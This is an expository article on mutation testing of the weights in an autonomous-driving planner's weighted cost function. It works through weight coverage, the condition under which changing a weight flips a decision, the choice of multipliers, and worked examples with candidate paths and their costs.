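# Mutation testing of the weights in an AI agent's objective

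## What problem does mutating an objective's weights solve?

Mutation testing of weights checks the tests of an agent that chooses by adding up scores, as many agents do. The path planner of a self-driving car, for example, may score each path for closeness to other vehicles, comfort and respect for the speed limit, multiply each score by a number that sets how much it counts, and add the results. The function that the agent minimises or maximises is its *objective*, each component of that function is a *term*, and the number that multiplies a term is its *weight*. The tester changes one weight, reruns the tests and looks for any test on which the agent behaves differently. If there is none, the tests have given no evidence that the term matters.

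Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019), in *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner*, developed the idea on a planner supplied by an industrial partner. At every timestep, this planner lists short paths from the front of the car to a grid of points ahead of it, computes a cost for each path, and takes the one with the lowest cost. The cost reflects safety, the physical limits of the vehicle, road rules and comfort. One weight multiplies the path's largest sideways acceleration, and another is a flat penalty for exceeding the speed limit. The planner runs in a simulator on *scenarios*, each of which specifies a road, the car's starting position and speed, and the other objects on the road. A set of scenarios is an *evaluation suite*, and its designers need to know when it contains enough scenarios.

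### Why running every line says so little

Programmers usually answer that question with a coverage criterion, a rule stating what a suite must exercise to count as sufficient. The common ones are structural: the suite must run every line of the code, say, or take every branch both ways. A small invented planner shows what goes wrong. Its cost function has three terms:

```
cost = 10 * closeness(path)
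cost = cost + 2 * sideways_acceleration(path)
if speed(path) > limit:
    cost = cost + 50
```

The car comes up behind a parked vehicle, and the planner has three candidate paths.

| Candidate | Closeness | Sideways acceleration | Over the limit? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle pass | 0.4 | 1 | no | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 |
| Wide pass | 0.1 | 3 | no | 1 + 6 + 0 = 7 |
| Fast pass | 0.6 | 2 | yes | 6 + 4 + 50 = 60 |

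The planner takes the gentle pass. Setting the speeding penalty to 0 lowers the fast pass's total to 10, which is still the highest of the three. Setting the penalty to 500 doesn't change the choice either, and nor does any other value from zero upwards. But setting the sideways-acceleration weight to 0 lowers the wide pass's total to 1, and the car takes that path instead.

Yet this single scenario runs every line and takes both sides of the branch, since two candidates skip the penalty and one incurs it. A planner that lists candidates reaches this kind of coverage easily, because its grid nearly always includes some bad paths that trigger the penalties and then lose, often for other reasons as well. A thousand scenarios like this one would leave structural coverage at 100%, yet a mistake that changed the 50 to a 5 would go undetected in all of them.

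*Shake Those System Parameters!* (Laurent and Arcaini, 2021) points out that in decision systems that weigh several aspects of a problem in one mathematical function, simple tests that exercise only one type of decision can satisfy the classic structural criteria. It also compares such criteria with a weight-based one on a driving planner. *Software Entropy* (2026) reports a related finding for ordinary software, using the test suite of Astroalign, a package for aligning astronomical images. The suite's tests of degenerate cases each run between 20% and 27% of the lines, and its tests of the interface run 26.5%, so the two groups have similar line coverage. But when the paper measures how far each test narrows down the implementations that could still pass, the degenerate-case tests score zero or close to it, and the interface tests score highest. Astroalign is only one package and has no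 weighted objective, so this result supports little more than the general complaint about counting lines.

Testers can count traffic situations instead of lines of code, such as overtaking, turning right or giving way with various numbers of other cars. Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues consider this kind of coverage necessary for their planner too, but they point out that scenarios which look different can lead to the same decision. Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty*, likewise object that existing criteria for such systems do not guarantee that a test suite exercises different decisions. Testers have no list of all the kinds of decision the planner can make, so they cannot check each one. Nor can anyone say in general whether the planner chose two given paths for the same reason. The weights are at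 least a finite list, and each stands for a consideration that someone thought should influence the car.

### Mutants, and what it takes to kill one

Mutation testing checks how good a program's tests are. A tester makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change, and sees whether the tests can tell the copies from the original. A changed copy is a *mutant*, and the rule that produces it, such as "replace a plus sign with a minus sign" or "double this number", is a *mutation operator*. A test *kills* a mutant when the mutant's output on that test differs from the original's. *Mutation 2000* (Offutt and Untch) traces the method to a class term paper Richard Lipton wrote in 1971, and names *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) as the work generally cited as its origin.

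Three lines are enough to show how a change can fail to have any effect. This program decides whether a car should turn or brake, given the sideways acceleration that turning would involve:

```
turn   = 3 * sideways
brake  = 12
choice = "turn" if turn < brake else "brake"
```

The mutant has a 4 in place of the 3. Here is what happens on four inputs:

| Sideways acceleration | `turn`, original | `turn`, mutant | Choice, original | Choice, mutant |
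|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | turn | turn |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | turn | turn |
| 3.5 | 10.5 | 14 | turn | brake |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | brake | brake |

All four inputs reach the altered line. At 0, the change has no effect even there. At 2 and 5, it changes the program's internal state by giving `turn a different number, but the comparison on the last line has the same result as before. The output changes only at 3.5. Offutt and Untch describe these steps as three conditions that a test must meet to kill a mutant: the test must reach the changed statement (reachability), running that statement must put the program into a different state (necessity), and the difference must carry through to the output (sufficiency).

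There are two standards for a kill, which differ in how much of this chain they require. *Strong mutation*, the original standard, compares final outputs, so only the input 3.5 kills the mutant. *Weak mutation*, which William Howden proposed in 1982, compares internal states just after the changed code has run, so 2, 3.5 and 5 all kill it. Weak mutation saves execution time because the tester need not run each mutant to the end. Offutt and Untch describe a system called Leonardo in which tests built to the weak standard were almost as effective as tests built to the strong one, and the saving was at least half the execution time.

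That result comes from conventional programs and probably does not carry over to weighted objectives. In the three-line program, any nonzero sideways acceleration kills the mutant weakly, but killing it strongly requires an input between 3 and 4, where the original turns and the mutant brakes. Choosing the lowest-cost option discards nearly all information about the costs except which is lowest, so most changes to a sum do not affect the choice. Under the weak criterion, a weight's mutant is killed whenever its term contributes anything to any candidate's cost. This adds little to what code coverage already provides, so the tester has to check the choice to learn something new.

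The share of mutants that a suite kills is its *mutation score*. Suppose a suite has the inputs 2 and 5, and three mutants replace the 3 with 0, 4 and 6. The input 5 kills the mutant with the 0, because that mutant turns where the original brakes. The input 2 kills the mutant with the 6, because its turning cost rises to 12 and is no longer below the cost of braking. The mutant with the 4 survives both inputs, so the score is two out of three. The tester can use the surviving mutant to work out where to look for another test. Adding the input 3.5 brings the score to three out of three.

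Sometimes no test can distinguish a mutant from the original, which makes it an *equivalent mutant*. Suppose the car physically cannot exceed a sideways acceleration of 2.5. Then the penalty for turning never exceeds 10 in the mutant with a weight of 4, so the car always turns, as it does under the original. Testers leave equivalent mutants out of the score when they can identify them, but no general procedure can identify them all. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) gives a short proof of this. If some automatic method always produced a suite that distinguished a program from every non-equivalent alternative, one could decide whether any two programs were equivalent by running both on that suite, and that question is undecidable for most interesting programming languages.

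### What one change at a time can miss

Mutation testing traditionally relies on two ideas to justify using mutants with one small change each as stand-ins for real errors, which may be large and tangled. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that a capable programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one. The coupling effect, which DeMillo and colleagues proposed in 1978, holds that tests which uncover simple errors are often effective against much more complex ones too.

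The coupling effect is a tendency with exceptions. Budd and colleagues studied decision tables, which are programs made of rules. Each rule lists a yes, a no or a "don't care" for every condition, and the actions to take when the conditions match. Their mutants replace a single "don't care" with a yes or a no. They proved that if no two rules prescribe the same actions, and a few milder assumptions hold, a test suite that kills all these mutants also distinguishes the table from every non-equivalent table with the same conditions and actions. Without that restriction on the rules, the guarantee fails. In their example with four conditions, one table acts when conditions 1 and 3 agree, and the other acts when conditions 2 and 4 agree. Eight test inputs kill every mutant of the first table, but the two tables give the same answer on all eight and differ on each of the other eight possible inputs.

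A weighted objective looks more like the exception than the rule, because quite different considerations can lead to the same chosen path. A test suite may therefore show that every weight matters and still fail to distinguish the intended balance of weights from a rather different one. Laurent and colleagues do not rely on the traditional justification. They alter weights to provoke a different decision if the weighted term affects it, rather than to imitate mistakes an engineer might make.

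### The analogy with Boolean conditions

The closer relative is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion from aviation software. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) defines it as requiring tests to show that each condition within a decision independently and correctly affects the outcome. For example, a car might be programmed to brake if there is an obstacle or a red light. Two tests, one with only an obstacle and one with neither, satisfy the weaker requirement that the decision come out both true and false, but a program that ignored red lights would pass them. MC/DC requires a third test, with a red light and no obstacle, in which the light alone determines the result.

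MC/DC also requires far fewer tests than trying every combination of conditions. For 36 conditions, it needs about 37 tests, while trying every combination takes 2^36, or about 69 billion, which would take some 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Changing weights one at a time reduces the number of tests in the same way. With ten alternative values for each of six weights, there are a million combinations but only sixty single changes.

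Laurent and colleagues themselves compare weight mutation to MC/DC. MC/DC checks whether flipping one condition flips the decision, and they check whether altering one weight alters the path. The parallel is loose in places. A weight has infinitely many other values, while a condition has only one, so a few failed attempts to change the path do not prove that no value would. MC/DC also compares two tests of one unchanged program, while weight mutation holds the scenario fixed and changes the program. The most important difference comes from the word "correctly" in Chilenski and Miller's definition. An avionics tester has requirements that specify the right outcome, but weight mutation shows only that the path changed, and the new path could be better or worse.

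### The claim, and two questions behind it

Laurent and colleagues call it a minimal condition on testing the planner that each weight affects at least one decision in at least one test. Stating the condition precisely only requires defining what counts as a different path. Meeting the condition does not make a suite good. But if a suite fails it, there is some weight for which no value the tester tried changed the agent's behavior in any test, so good results on that suite are not evidence that the designers set that weight well.

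A mutated weight can survive the tests for two reasons, which call for different responses. Either the suite lacks a scenario in which the term would change the agent's behaviour, or no such scenario exists and the mutant is equivalent to the original. Conventional testers mostly treat equivalent mutants as a nuisance and exclude them from the count. In an agent's objective, an equivalent mutant may be the more valuable discovery, because someone added the term to influence behaviour and it does not. Laurent and colleagues suggest that one could then report a problem in the planner itself.

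In the invented planner, a mutant of the speeding penalty could survive either because the suite lacks a scenario that would expose it or because the penalty has no effect on what the car does. Suppose the tester adds a scenario in which a lorry is closing in from behind, with no sideways acceleration on either path. Keeping to the limit gives a closeness of 0.9 and a cost of 9, while speeding up gives a closeness of 0.1 and a cost of 1 plus the penalty. The car keeps to the limit when the penalty is 50 and speeds when it is 0, so the new scenario kills the mutant, and the suite was at fault for lacking it. Suppose instead that another component discards every path above the limit before the planner scores any of them. No scenario can then kill a mutant of that weight. The car still keeps to the limit, but an engineer who thinks the 50 in the configuration file is the reason is mistaken,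 and would find that out only when someone removed the other component.

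## When does changing a weight change a decision?

In their 2019 paper, Laurent and colleagues treat the planner as a function that takes a scenario and returns a path, which is a list of moments with the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration at each. Let M be whatever the tester measures on that path, such as the car's smallest distance from any other object. *Weight coverage* then has this definition:

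```
Scenario s covers weight w_i under metric M if
there is some other value w_i' such that
    M(path on s with w_i)  ≠  M(path on s with w_i')
while every other weight keeps its original value.
```

Coverage depends on the choice of M, because a mutant may take a different path and still pass the nearest object at the same distance. The definition also puts no limit on the alternative value, so a single success at an unreasonably large weight would be enough for coverage.

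The definition compares whole paths, and each path results from many small decisions. It is easiest to start by working out when a new weight changes a single decision.

### Equal additions cancel out

Changing a weight adds some amount, positive or negative, to each candidate's cost. Laurent and colleagues point out that if the weighted term is irrelevant to the situation, this amount is the same for every candidate. The costs then stay in the same order, and the planner picks the same candidate. If the term is relevant, the amounts differ and the order could change.

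Suppose a car's objective includes a flat penalty of 50 for speeding. If every candidate stays under the limit, the penalty adds 0 to all of them. If the car is already going so fast that every candidate breaks the limit, it adds 50 to all of them. The penalty doesn't affect the choice in either case, although in the second it may be the largest number in the sum.

Changing a weight can change the agent's choice only if it adds different amounts to the candidates' scores. Even then, the original choice may have too large a lead for the change to overcome.

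### The flip condition

Let *a* be the option that the agent chose and *b* a rival. Three quantities decide whether a new weight would make *b* cheaper than *a*:

- G is the cost of *b* minus the cost of *a*. It is positive, since the agent chose *a*.
- w is the weight of the term in question, also positive.
- D is the amount by which *b* exceeds *a* on that term, before weighting. If *b* has a risk of 0.5 and *a* a risk of 0.1, D is 0.4.

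The term accounts for wD of the gap, and the other terms account for the remaining G − wD. Multiplying the weight by K turns the term's share into KwD and leaves the rest alone. The new gap is therefore G − wD + KwD, and *b* becomes cheaper than *a* when this is negative:

```
G + (K - 1) * w * D < 0
```

When D is zero, the left side is just G, which is positive whatever K is. This is the case of equal additions.

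When D is positive, *b* does worse on the term than *a*. Raising the weight puts *b* further behind, so the weight must fall for *b* to win. Rearranging gives K < 1 − G/(wD). If wD is no larger than G, that bound is zero or below, and even deleting the term won't put *b* ahead. Deletion favours *b* only if its other weighted terms add up to less than *a*'s.

When D is negative, *b* does better on the term, so the weight has to rise to change the decision. The bound is K > 1 + G/(w|D|), where |D| is the absolute value of D. Some K always satisfies this, though it may be enormous.

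If the new gap is exactly zero, the two options tie and the result depends on how the agent breaks ties.

In the invented planner, only the fast pass exceeded the speed limit, so its D for the speeding penalty was positive. G was 54 and wD was 50, so neither deleting the penalty nor raising it could put the fast pass ahead.

These cases also show that a weight has no influence on a decision at any value from zero upwards exactly when no rival does better than the chosen option on the term and the chosen option still has the lowest total without it. If weights could also be negative, any rival with a D other than zero would overtake the chosen option at some value. The definition of Laurent and colleagues doesn't exclude negative weights, but an agent with one would seek out risk or discomfort, and none of their mutants has one.

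### Three paths past a lorry

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a slow lorry. The car's objective has a weight of 10 on safety, 2 on comfort and 1 on delay. On path A, the car stays behind the lorry for a while. On path B, it squeezes past, and on path C, it accelerates hard and passes with plenty of room.

| Path | Risk | Acceleration | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
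| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 5 + 1 + 2.2 = 8.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 + 6 + 0.5 = 7.5 |

The car takes path A. The gap G is 1.2 for B and 0.5 for C. Putting these into the flip condition gives the values of K at which each rival becomes cheaper than A:

| Term | Rival | wD | Cheaper than A when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | B | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | K < 0.7 |
| Safety | C | 10 × 0 = 0 | never |
| Comfort | B | 2 × (−0.5) = −1 | K > 2.2 |
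| Comfort | C | 2 × 2 = 4 | K < 0.875 |
| Delay | B | 1 × (−1.8) = −1.8 | K > 1.67 |
| Delay | C | 1 × (−3.5) = −3.5 | K > 1.14 |

At K = 0.6 the safety weight is 6, and the costs of A, B and C become 6.6, 6.2 and 7.1, so the car chooses B and squeezes past the lorry. Increasing the safety weight never changes the decision, because A, the original choice, is tied with C for the lowest risk.

Either lowering or raising the comfort weight can change the choice. Halving it gives costs of 6, 7.7 and 4.5 for A, B and C, so the car takes C, whose hard acceleration now counts for less. Tripling it gives 11, 10.2 and 19.5, so the car takes B, the smoothest of the three.

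Deleting the delay term leaves A at 3, B at 6 and C at 7, so A wins more easily than before, because it has the worst delay of the three. But increasing the delay weight by about 14% is enough to make the car take C. A tester who tried only deletion would see the same decision and might wrongly conclude that delay is irrelevant to it.

The delay rows also show that predicting the agent's choice requires comparing all the paths. B has a lower cost than A once K passes 1.67, but by then C has a lower cost than both. At K = 2, the costs of A, B and C are 11, 10.4 and 8. The flip condition identifies every path with a lower cost than A, and the agent takes the one with the lowest.

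Suppose the objective also has a speeding penalty of 50 and all three paths break the limit. The costs rise to 57, 58.2 and 57.5. Deleting the penalty returns them to 7, 8.2 and 7.5, and multiplying it by 10 makes them 507, 508.2 and 507.5. In every case the second and third paths cost 1.2 and 0.5 more than the first, so the decision stays the same and can't cover the penalty's weight in this scenario.

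### An older calculation

Operations researchers also use weighted sums to choose among projects, sites or machines. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, describe the weighted sum as the earliest and probably the most widely used method in that field. They also survey ways to test how much a ranking depends on its weights. Masuda's 1990 method measures how strongly the final scores respond to changes in the data, but scores can change a lot without any two options swapping places. Triantaphyllou and Sanchez (1997) changed one weight or one performance value at a time and checked for a swap. Their test resembles strong mutation because it checks the final ranking, while Masuda's resembles weak mutation because it checks the scores used to produce that ranking.

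*A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) uses almost the same formula as the flip condition. It ranks 85 retired coal sites in the United States and computes, for each pair of sites and each criterion, the smallest percentage change in the criterion's weight that would reverse the pair's order. In the notation used here, that percentage is 100 × G/(wD). For path B and the safety weight, it is 100 × 1.2/4, a cut of 30%, which agrees with the bound of 0.7. The framework also requires wD to be at least G, so that the weight is large enough to absorb the cut. It compares all 3,570 pairs because it ranks all 85 sites. An agent that only has to pick the best of 85 options needs 84 comparisons for each weight.

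*Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model* (O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the range over which one weight can move before the ranking changes. Earlier analysts often found this range by trying values or searching step by step, but for weighted sums the new method gives it exactly, without simulation. A similar range exists for the top choice alone. Each rival sets a lower limit on K, an upper limit, or no limit, so the values that keep A in first place form a single interval. In the example, this interval is 7 upwards for the safety weight, 1.75 to 4.4 for the comfort weight, and 0 to about 1.14 for the delay weight.

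The interval that preserves the whole ranking can be narrower than the one that preserves the decision. B overtakes C for second place when the safety weight drops below 8.25, but the car keeps taking A until the weight drops below 7. A swap between two losing paths doesn't count toward weight coverage.

The example also shows that a decision can be less sensitive to a large weight than to a small one. Safety has by far the largest weight, and its weight must be cut by 30% to change the decision. Cutting the comfort weight by 12.5% is enough, as is raising the delay weight, the smallest of the three, by about 14%. This is partly because the size of a weight depends on the units of its term. If the designers expressed risk in percent, path B would have a risk of 50, and a weight of 0.1 would give the same costs as before. Triantaphyllou and colleagues warn that summing criteria in different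 units amounts to "adding apples and oranges". An agent's designer therefore has to choose weights that also convert the terms to a common scale. The choice of units doesn't affect a test that multiplies a weight by K, because the flip condition contains only the product wD, which is the same in any units.

### Only the ratios between weights matter

If all three weights in the example are multiplied by 10, the costs become 70, 82 and 75, and the car still takes A. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every cost by that number, so the same option still has the lowest cost. The bounds on K don't change either, because G and wD scale by the same factor.

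The agent's choices depend only on the ratios 10 : 2 : 1. A mutant that doubles every weight is equivalent to the original in every scenario, so a tester gains nothing by running it. Doubling the safety weight has the same effect as halving the other two. Operations researchers usually rescale their weights to add up to one, which also leaves the choices unchanged because it multiplies every weight by the same positive number.

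Theorists of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by maximising a reward, have proved similar results for objectives that accumulate over time. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) uses the fact that the only changes to values that preserve preferences between gambles are multiplying them all by a positive number and adding the same constant to each. The multiplication corresponds to rescaling the weights, and the constant corresponds to a term that is equal for every candidate.

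A term can also cancel out less visibly, over a long sequence of actions. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem by Skalse and Abate that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling and two other kinds of change. One moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The other, potential shaping, gives the agent credit for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for the passage of time, when the agent leaves. A potential-shaping term varies from moment to moment, but its total over a complete course of action depends only on the starting state, so changing its weight cannot change which policy is best. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead would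 still react to the term, because its candidate plans end in different states and it stops counting before the credit is taken back.

Both kinds of cancelling require the agent to compare costs only with one another. Suppose the car made an emergency stop whenever its lowest-cost path had a cost above 60. Multiplying all the weights by 10 would then raise the cost of A from 7 to 70 and stop the car. A speeding penalty that was equal for all three paths could also stop the car. The three-line program that chose between turning and braking also had a fixed number, a braking cost of 12, so changing its only weight could change its output.

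### From one decision to a whole scenario

During a simulation, the planner may make hundreds of decisions, and each has its own interval of harmless values for a given weight. The entire path stays the same only if the weight lies in all of these intervals. If the safety weight can fall to 7 without changing the decision behind the lorry, but only to 9.5 without changing another decision five seconds later, any value below 9.5 changes the path. Scenarios in which candidates are nearly tied are therefore the most likely to kill a mutant.

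A value that the tester leaves out might have changed the behaviour. Laurent and colleagues think this unlikely to affect their conclusions, because their planner's cost function is linear, so an untried value would have to cause a greater change than the mutants do. The intervals support this view as long as the tester compares exact paths and the simulator gives the same result every time. If neither the smallest nor the largest value tried changes the path, no value between them can, because the first decision is the same, so the car reaches the same position for the second decision, and so on to the end. Only a value outside the tested range could still have an effect, and Laurent and colleagues question whether that would mean much, given how extreme the weight would have to be.

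The argument fails for a coarser metric. Suppose M is the car's smallest distance from a parked van. The original car passes the van on the right at 2 metres, and a car with no comfort term passes it on the left, also at 2 metres. A car with half the comfort weight might pass on the right at 1 metre. Halving the weight would then change M even though deleting the term does not.

Even with exact paths, the flip condition can locate only the first decision that changes. After that, the mutant is in a different place and chooses among different candidates, so the tester has to run the simulation to find out where it ends up. It may brake slightly earlier and otherwise follow much the same path, or it may miss a gap in traffic and wait half a minute.

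### The procedure and its cost

In practice, the tester estimates weight coverage as follows:

1. Choose the evaluation suite, the metric M and the smallest difference in M that will count as a change in behaviour.
2. Run the unchanged agent on every scenario and record M.
3. For each weight, make several mutants by multiplying that weight by each number on a fixed list, such as 0, 0.5, 2 and 10, and leave the other weights alone.
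4. Run every mutant on every scenario, with the same starting conditions as before.
5. Compare each of these runs with the unchanged agent's run on the same scenario. If M differs by more than the chosen amount, the scenario kills the mutant.
6. Count a weight as covered if at least one scenario kills at least one of its mutants.

A kill proves that the suite covers the weight, because coverage requires only one value that makes a difference. The absence of a kill is only evidence that the suite doesn't cover the weight, and the strength of that evidence depends on the values tried.

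Testing n weights at m values each produces nm mutants. Running the mutants and the original in S scenarios takes S × (1 + nm) simulations. Laurent and colleagues used 10 scenarios, 6 weights and 7 values per weight, which makes 42 mutants and 10 × 43 = 430 simulations. An eleventh scenario would have added 43 simulations, and a seventh weight would have added 70.

A tester who only wants to know which weights the suite covers can stop testing a weight once a scenario kills one of its mutants. If one scenario killed the first mutant of all six weights, seven simulations would be enough. For weights that the suite doesn't cover, the tester still has to run all 70 of their simulations. A tester who stops early also doesn't get the mutation score or the record of which scenarios cover which weights.

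These figures assume that one run per scenario is enough. In the 2019 simulator, the other road users follow courses fixed by the starting conditions and don't react to the car, so the original and the mutant meet identical traffic. In their 2023 work on parameter coverage, Laurent and colleagues stopped assuming that runs repeat exactly, because driving simulators can give slightly different results each time. They ran each comparison several times and used statistical methods to decide whether the behaviour had changed. Running each of the 430 simulations 20 times would take 8,600 runs. Laurent and colleagues report that suitable heuristics can keep the amount of computation manageable.

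The 2023 work also extends the criterion from weights to other parameters, including decision thresholds, such as the acceleration above which a penalty applies. The procedure works for these without modification, but the flip condition doesn't. Moving a threshold changes which candidates incur the penalty but not its size, so a candidate's cost jumps at one threshold value and is constant everywhere else. An effect can then appear at a middle value and vanish at a larger one, so two extreme values that change nothing no longer rule out an effect at the values between them.

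## Which changes should be made to a weight?

In 2019, Laurent and colleagues made seven mutants for each of the planner's six weights, multiplying the weight by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 or 10. They included 0 and 10 as extreme changes and the other five to show the effect of smaller ones.

Laurent and colleagues chose these numbers to disturb the planner rather than to imitate mistakes, and they leave operators based on knowledge of the system to future work. In ordinary mutation testing, an operator usually imitates a mistake that a programmer might make. Pitest, a mutation testing tool for Java, can negate a value or replace "less than" with "less than or equal to". The reference table *Mutation Operators* also lists an operator that raises or lowers a number by one. That would be a poor way to change weights, because adding one changes a weight of 50 by 2% but multiplies a weight of 0.1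 by 11. Multiplying by a fixed number avoids this problem.

*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) takes the opposite view, that mutation operators for self-driving cars must represent real safety threats rather than arbitrary disturbances. Shin would start with a hazard analysis, identify a cause of unsafe driving, such as missing data about the vehicle in front, and write an operator that deletes that vehicle from the messages reaching the planner, perhaps for only one second. If the mutant survives, the tester knows of a realistic fault that the test suite would miss. A surviving weight mutant doesn't show this, because people might never set the speeding penalty to ten times its value.

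The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two methods have different aims. Shin wants to know whether the tests would catch a dangerous fault. Laurent and colleagues want to know whether a consideration ever affects a decision, and an unrealistic weight can reveal that just as well as a realistic one. Shin's method also relies on the coupling effect, and Shin acknowledges that researchers still have to check whether the effect holds for driving systems.

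### Why 0 and 10 do most of the work

For any single decision, the multipliers that preserve the agent's choice form an interval around 1, so if the smallest and largest multipliers tried don't change the exact path, no value between them can. The same reasoning applies to each side of 1 separately. If multiplying the comfort weight by 1.5 changes the car's path, multiplying it by 10 does too. At the first decision that the 1.5 mutant makes differently, 10 is also outside the interval, so the 10 mutant either departs from the original there or has already done so. This requires a linear cost, a simulator that repeats exactly, and a memoryless planner, which chooses at each timestep from the current situation alone.

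Likewise, multiplying a weight by 0 changes every path that multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.9 changes. But multipliers below 1 favour different alternative paths from multipliers above 1, so testing one extreme can't replace testing the other.

The argument only requires the cost to be linear in the weights, so it also works for the five of the six terms in the 2019 planner that are flat penalties, which apply when a path crosses a threshold such as a maximum curvature. The argument could fail for a planner that averaged its costs over several timesteps, because the mutant's stored costs would differ from the original's before their paths did.

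If any difference in path counts as a kill, 0 or 10 will cover any weight that the five milder multipliers cover. In the 2019 experiment, 0 and 10 together covered every weight that any of the seven multipliers covered, and using only those two would have reduced the number of simulations from 430 to 130.

The milder multipliers show how close a decision was. Take the chosen option's lead over a rival, G, and divide it by w|D|, the amount by which the weighted term separates the two. By the flip condition, each multiplier can overturn leads up to a certain size:

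| G divided by w\|D\| | Multiplier needed if the rival is worse on the term | Multiplier needed if the rival is better on the term |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Under 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Under 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Under 9 | none in the list | 10 |

A scenario that kills the 1.1 mutant therefore contains a decision in which the lead was less than a tenth of the term's contribution. The table also shows that the list includes larger increases than decreases. Multiplying by 10 can overturn a lead almost nine times the term's contribution, but deleting the term can't overturn a lead larger than that contribution. A decrease would need a multiplier of −8 to overturn leads as large as multiplying by 10 can.

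The argument for using only the extremes doesn't extend to outcomes such as minimum distance, because different paths can have the same outcome. In the example of the parked van, halving the comfort weight changed the car's minimum distance, but deleting the comfort term did not. A tester who measures such outcomes therefore has a reason to keep the intermediate values.

### Deletion, reversal and other operators

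Multiplying a weight by 0 deletes its term, and the result is easy to interpret because it shows what the agent would do without that term. Software testers do something similar in extreme mutation testing, where they remove the whole body of a method and see whether any test fails. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites an analysis of 19 open-source projects in which the median share of methods that could be emptied without any test failing was 10.1%. If a method has to return a value, the tester tries two different values and counts the method as untested only if no test fails with either. Weights also need a second value, because in the lorry example only an increase in the weight on delay changed the decision.

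Again provided that any path difference counts, reversing a weight's sign kills every mutant that deletion kills. It also kills some mutants when the original decision didn't depend on the weight. In the invented planner, deleting the 50-point speeding penalty left the fast pass at 10, still worse than the gentle pass at 6. Reversing the penalty lowers the fast pass to −40, and the car speeds because the objective now rewards it. The definition of weight coverage would accept this as a kill. Sign reversal is more useful for imitating a coding error.

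A tester who can read the candidates' costs can also calculate the exact multiplier at which a decision flips. To find the most sensitive weights, O'Shea and colleagues consider the allowable increase and the allowable decrease together, so that they don't call one weight the most sensitive when the two measures disagree. In the lorry example, comfort is more sensitive than safety in both directions. But comfort and delay have no clear order, because comfort has the smaller allowable decrease and delay has the smaller allowable increase. Calculating the flip value is more precise than trying seven multipliers, and the tester can then run a mutant just past that value to see how the smallest change that flips the decision affects the rest of the path.

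Changing a threshold can reveal a term that no multiplier would. Suppose the car in the lorry example also pays a flat penalty of 5 for any acceleration above 4. Paths A, B and C have accelerations of 1, 0.5 and 3, so none of them pays it and its weight has no effect. Here is what happens as the threshold falls:

| Threshold | Paths that pay | Costs of A, B and C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 7, 8.2, 7.5 | A |
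| 2 | C | 7, 8.2, 12.5 | A |
| 0.8 | A and C | 12, 8.2, 12.5 | B |
| 0.4 | all three | 12, 13.2, 12.5 | A |

Only the third threshold changes the choice, so a tester who tried just 4 and 0.4 would miss the effect. The tester should therefore try thresholds between the candidates' values.

Swapping two weights imitates a plausible mistake, such as listing them in the wrong order in a configuration file. But the result depends on the units. With weights of 10 on safety and 2 on comfort, a swap makes the car choose path B. If the designers had expressed risk in percent, with a safety weight of 0.1, the original car would behave the same, but the swap would make it choose path C. A swap also changes two weights at once, so a kill doesn't show which change caused it.

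### Two penalties that hide each other

Sometimes the tester has to change two weights at once to find out what either does. Suppose a car can wait behind a parked van or squeeze past it, and its objective has separate penalties for closeness and for collision risk. The table gives each term after weighting:

| Option | Delay | Closeness | Collision risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
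| Squeeze past | 1 | 8 | 8 | 17 |

With the original weights, the car waits. If the tester deletes only the closeness penalty, squeezing past has a total penalty of 9, so the car still waits. The same happens if the tester deletes only the collision-risk penalty. Raising either weight only increases the total penalty for squeezing past, so all 14 single-weight mutants survive. But if the tester deletes both penalties, the total falls to 1 and the car squeezes past.

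For two weights, the flip condition becomes:

```
G + (K1 - 1) * w1 * D1 + (K2 - 1) * w2 * D2 < 0
```

Here G is 11 and each penalty contributes 8. Deleting one leaves a gap of 3, and deleting both leaves −5.

Real objectives have overlaps like this. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of an objective that penalises both collisions and repair costs, so damage to the car counts twice. It suggests splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects and damage to the car, then removing the part the repair penalty already includes. In the 2019 planner, one weight multiplies the largest sideways acceleration and another adds a flat penalty when that acceleration passes a threshold.

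Researchers in formal verification, who prove that a system satisfies a specification, have met the same problem. In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman consider a system that must eventually grant every request. If two grants follow a request, removing either one leaves the specification satisfied, so a method that makes one change at a time marks both as uncovered. They propose a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this component without altering the outcome themselves. A component scores 1 if changing it alone alters the outcome, and 0 if it never matters. Each grant scores 1/2, as does each penalty in the van example.

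Chockler and colleagues also point out that redundancy can be welcome, because a component that scores 1 is a single point of failure, so an engineer might want two overlapping safety penalties. Acting on single-weight results one at a time is risky. If someone removed the closeness penalty because it appeared useless, the car would still wait, but only because of the collision-risk penalty.

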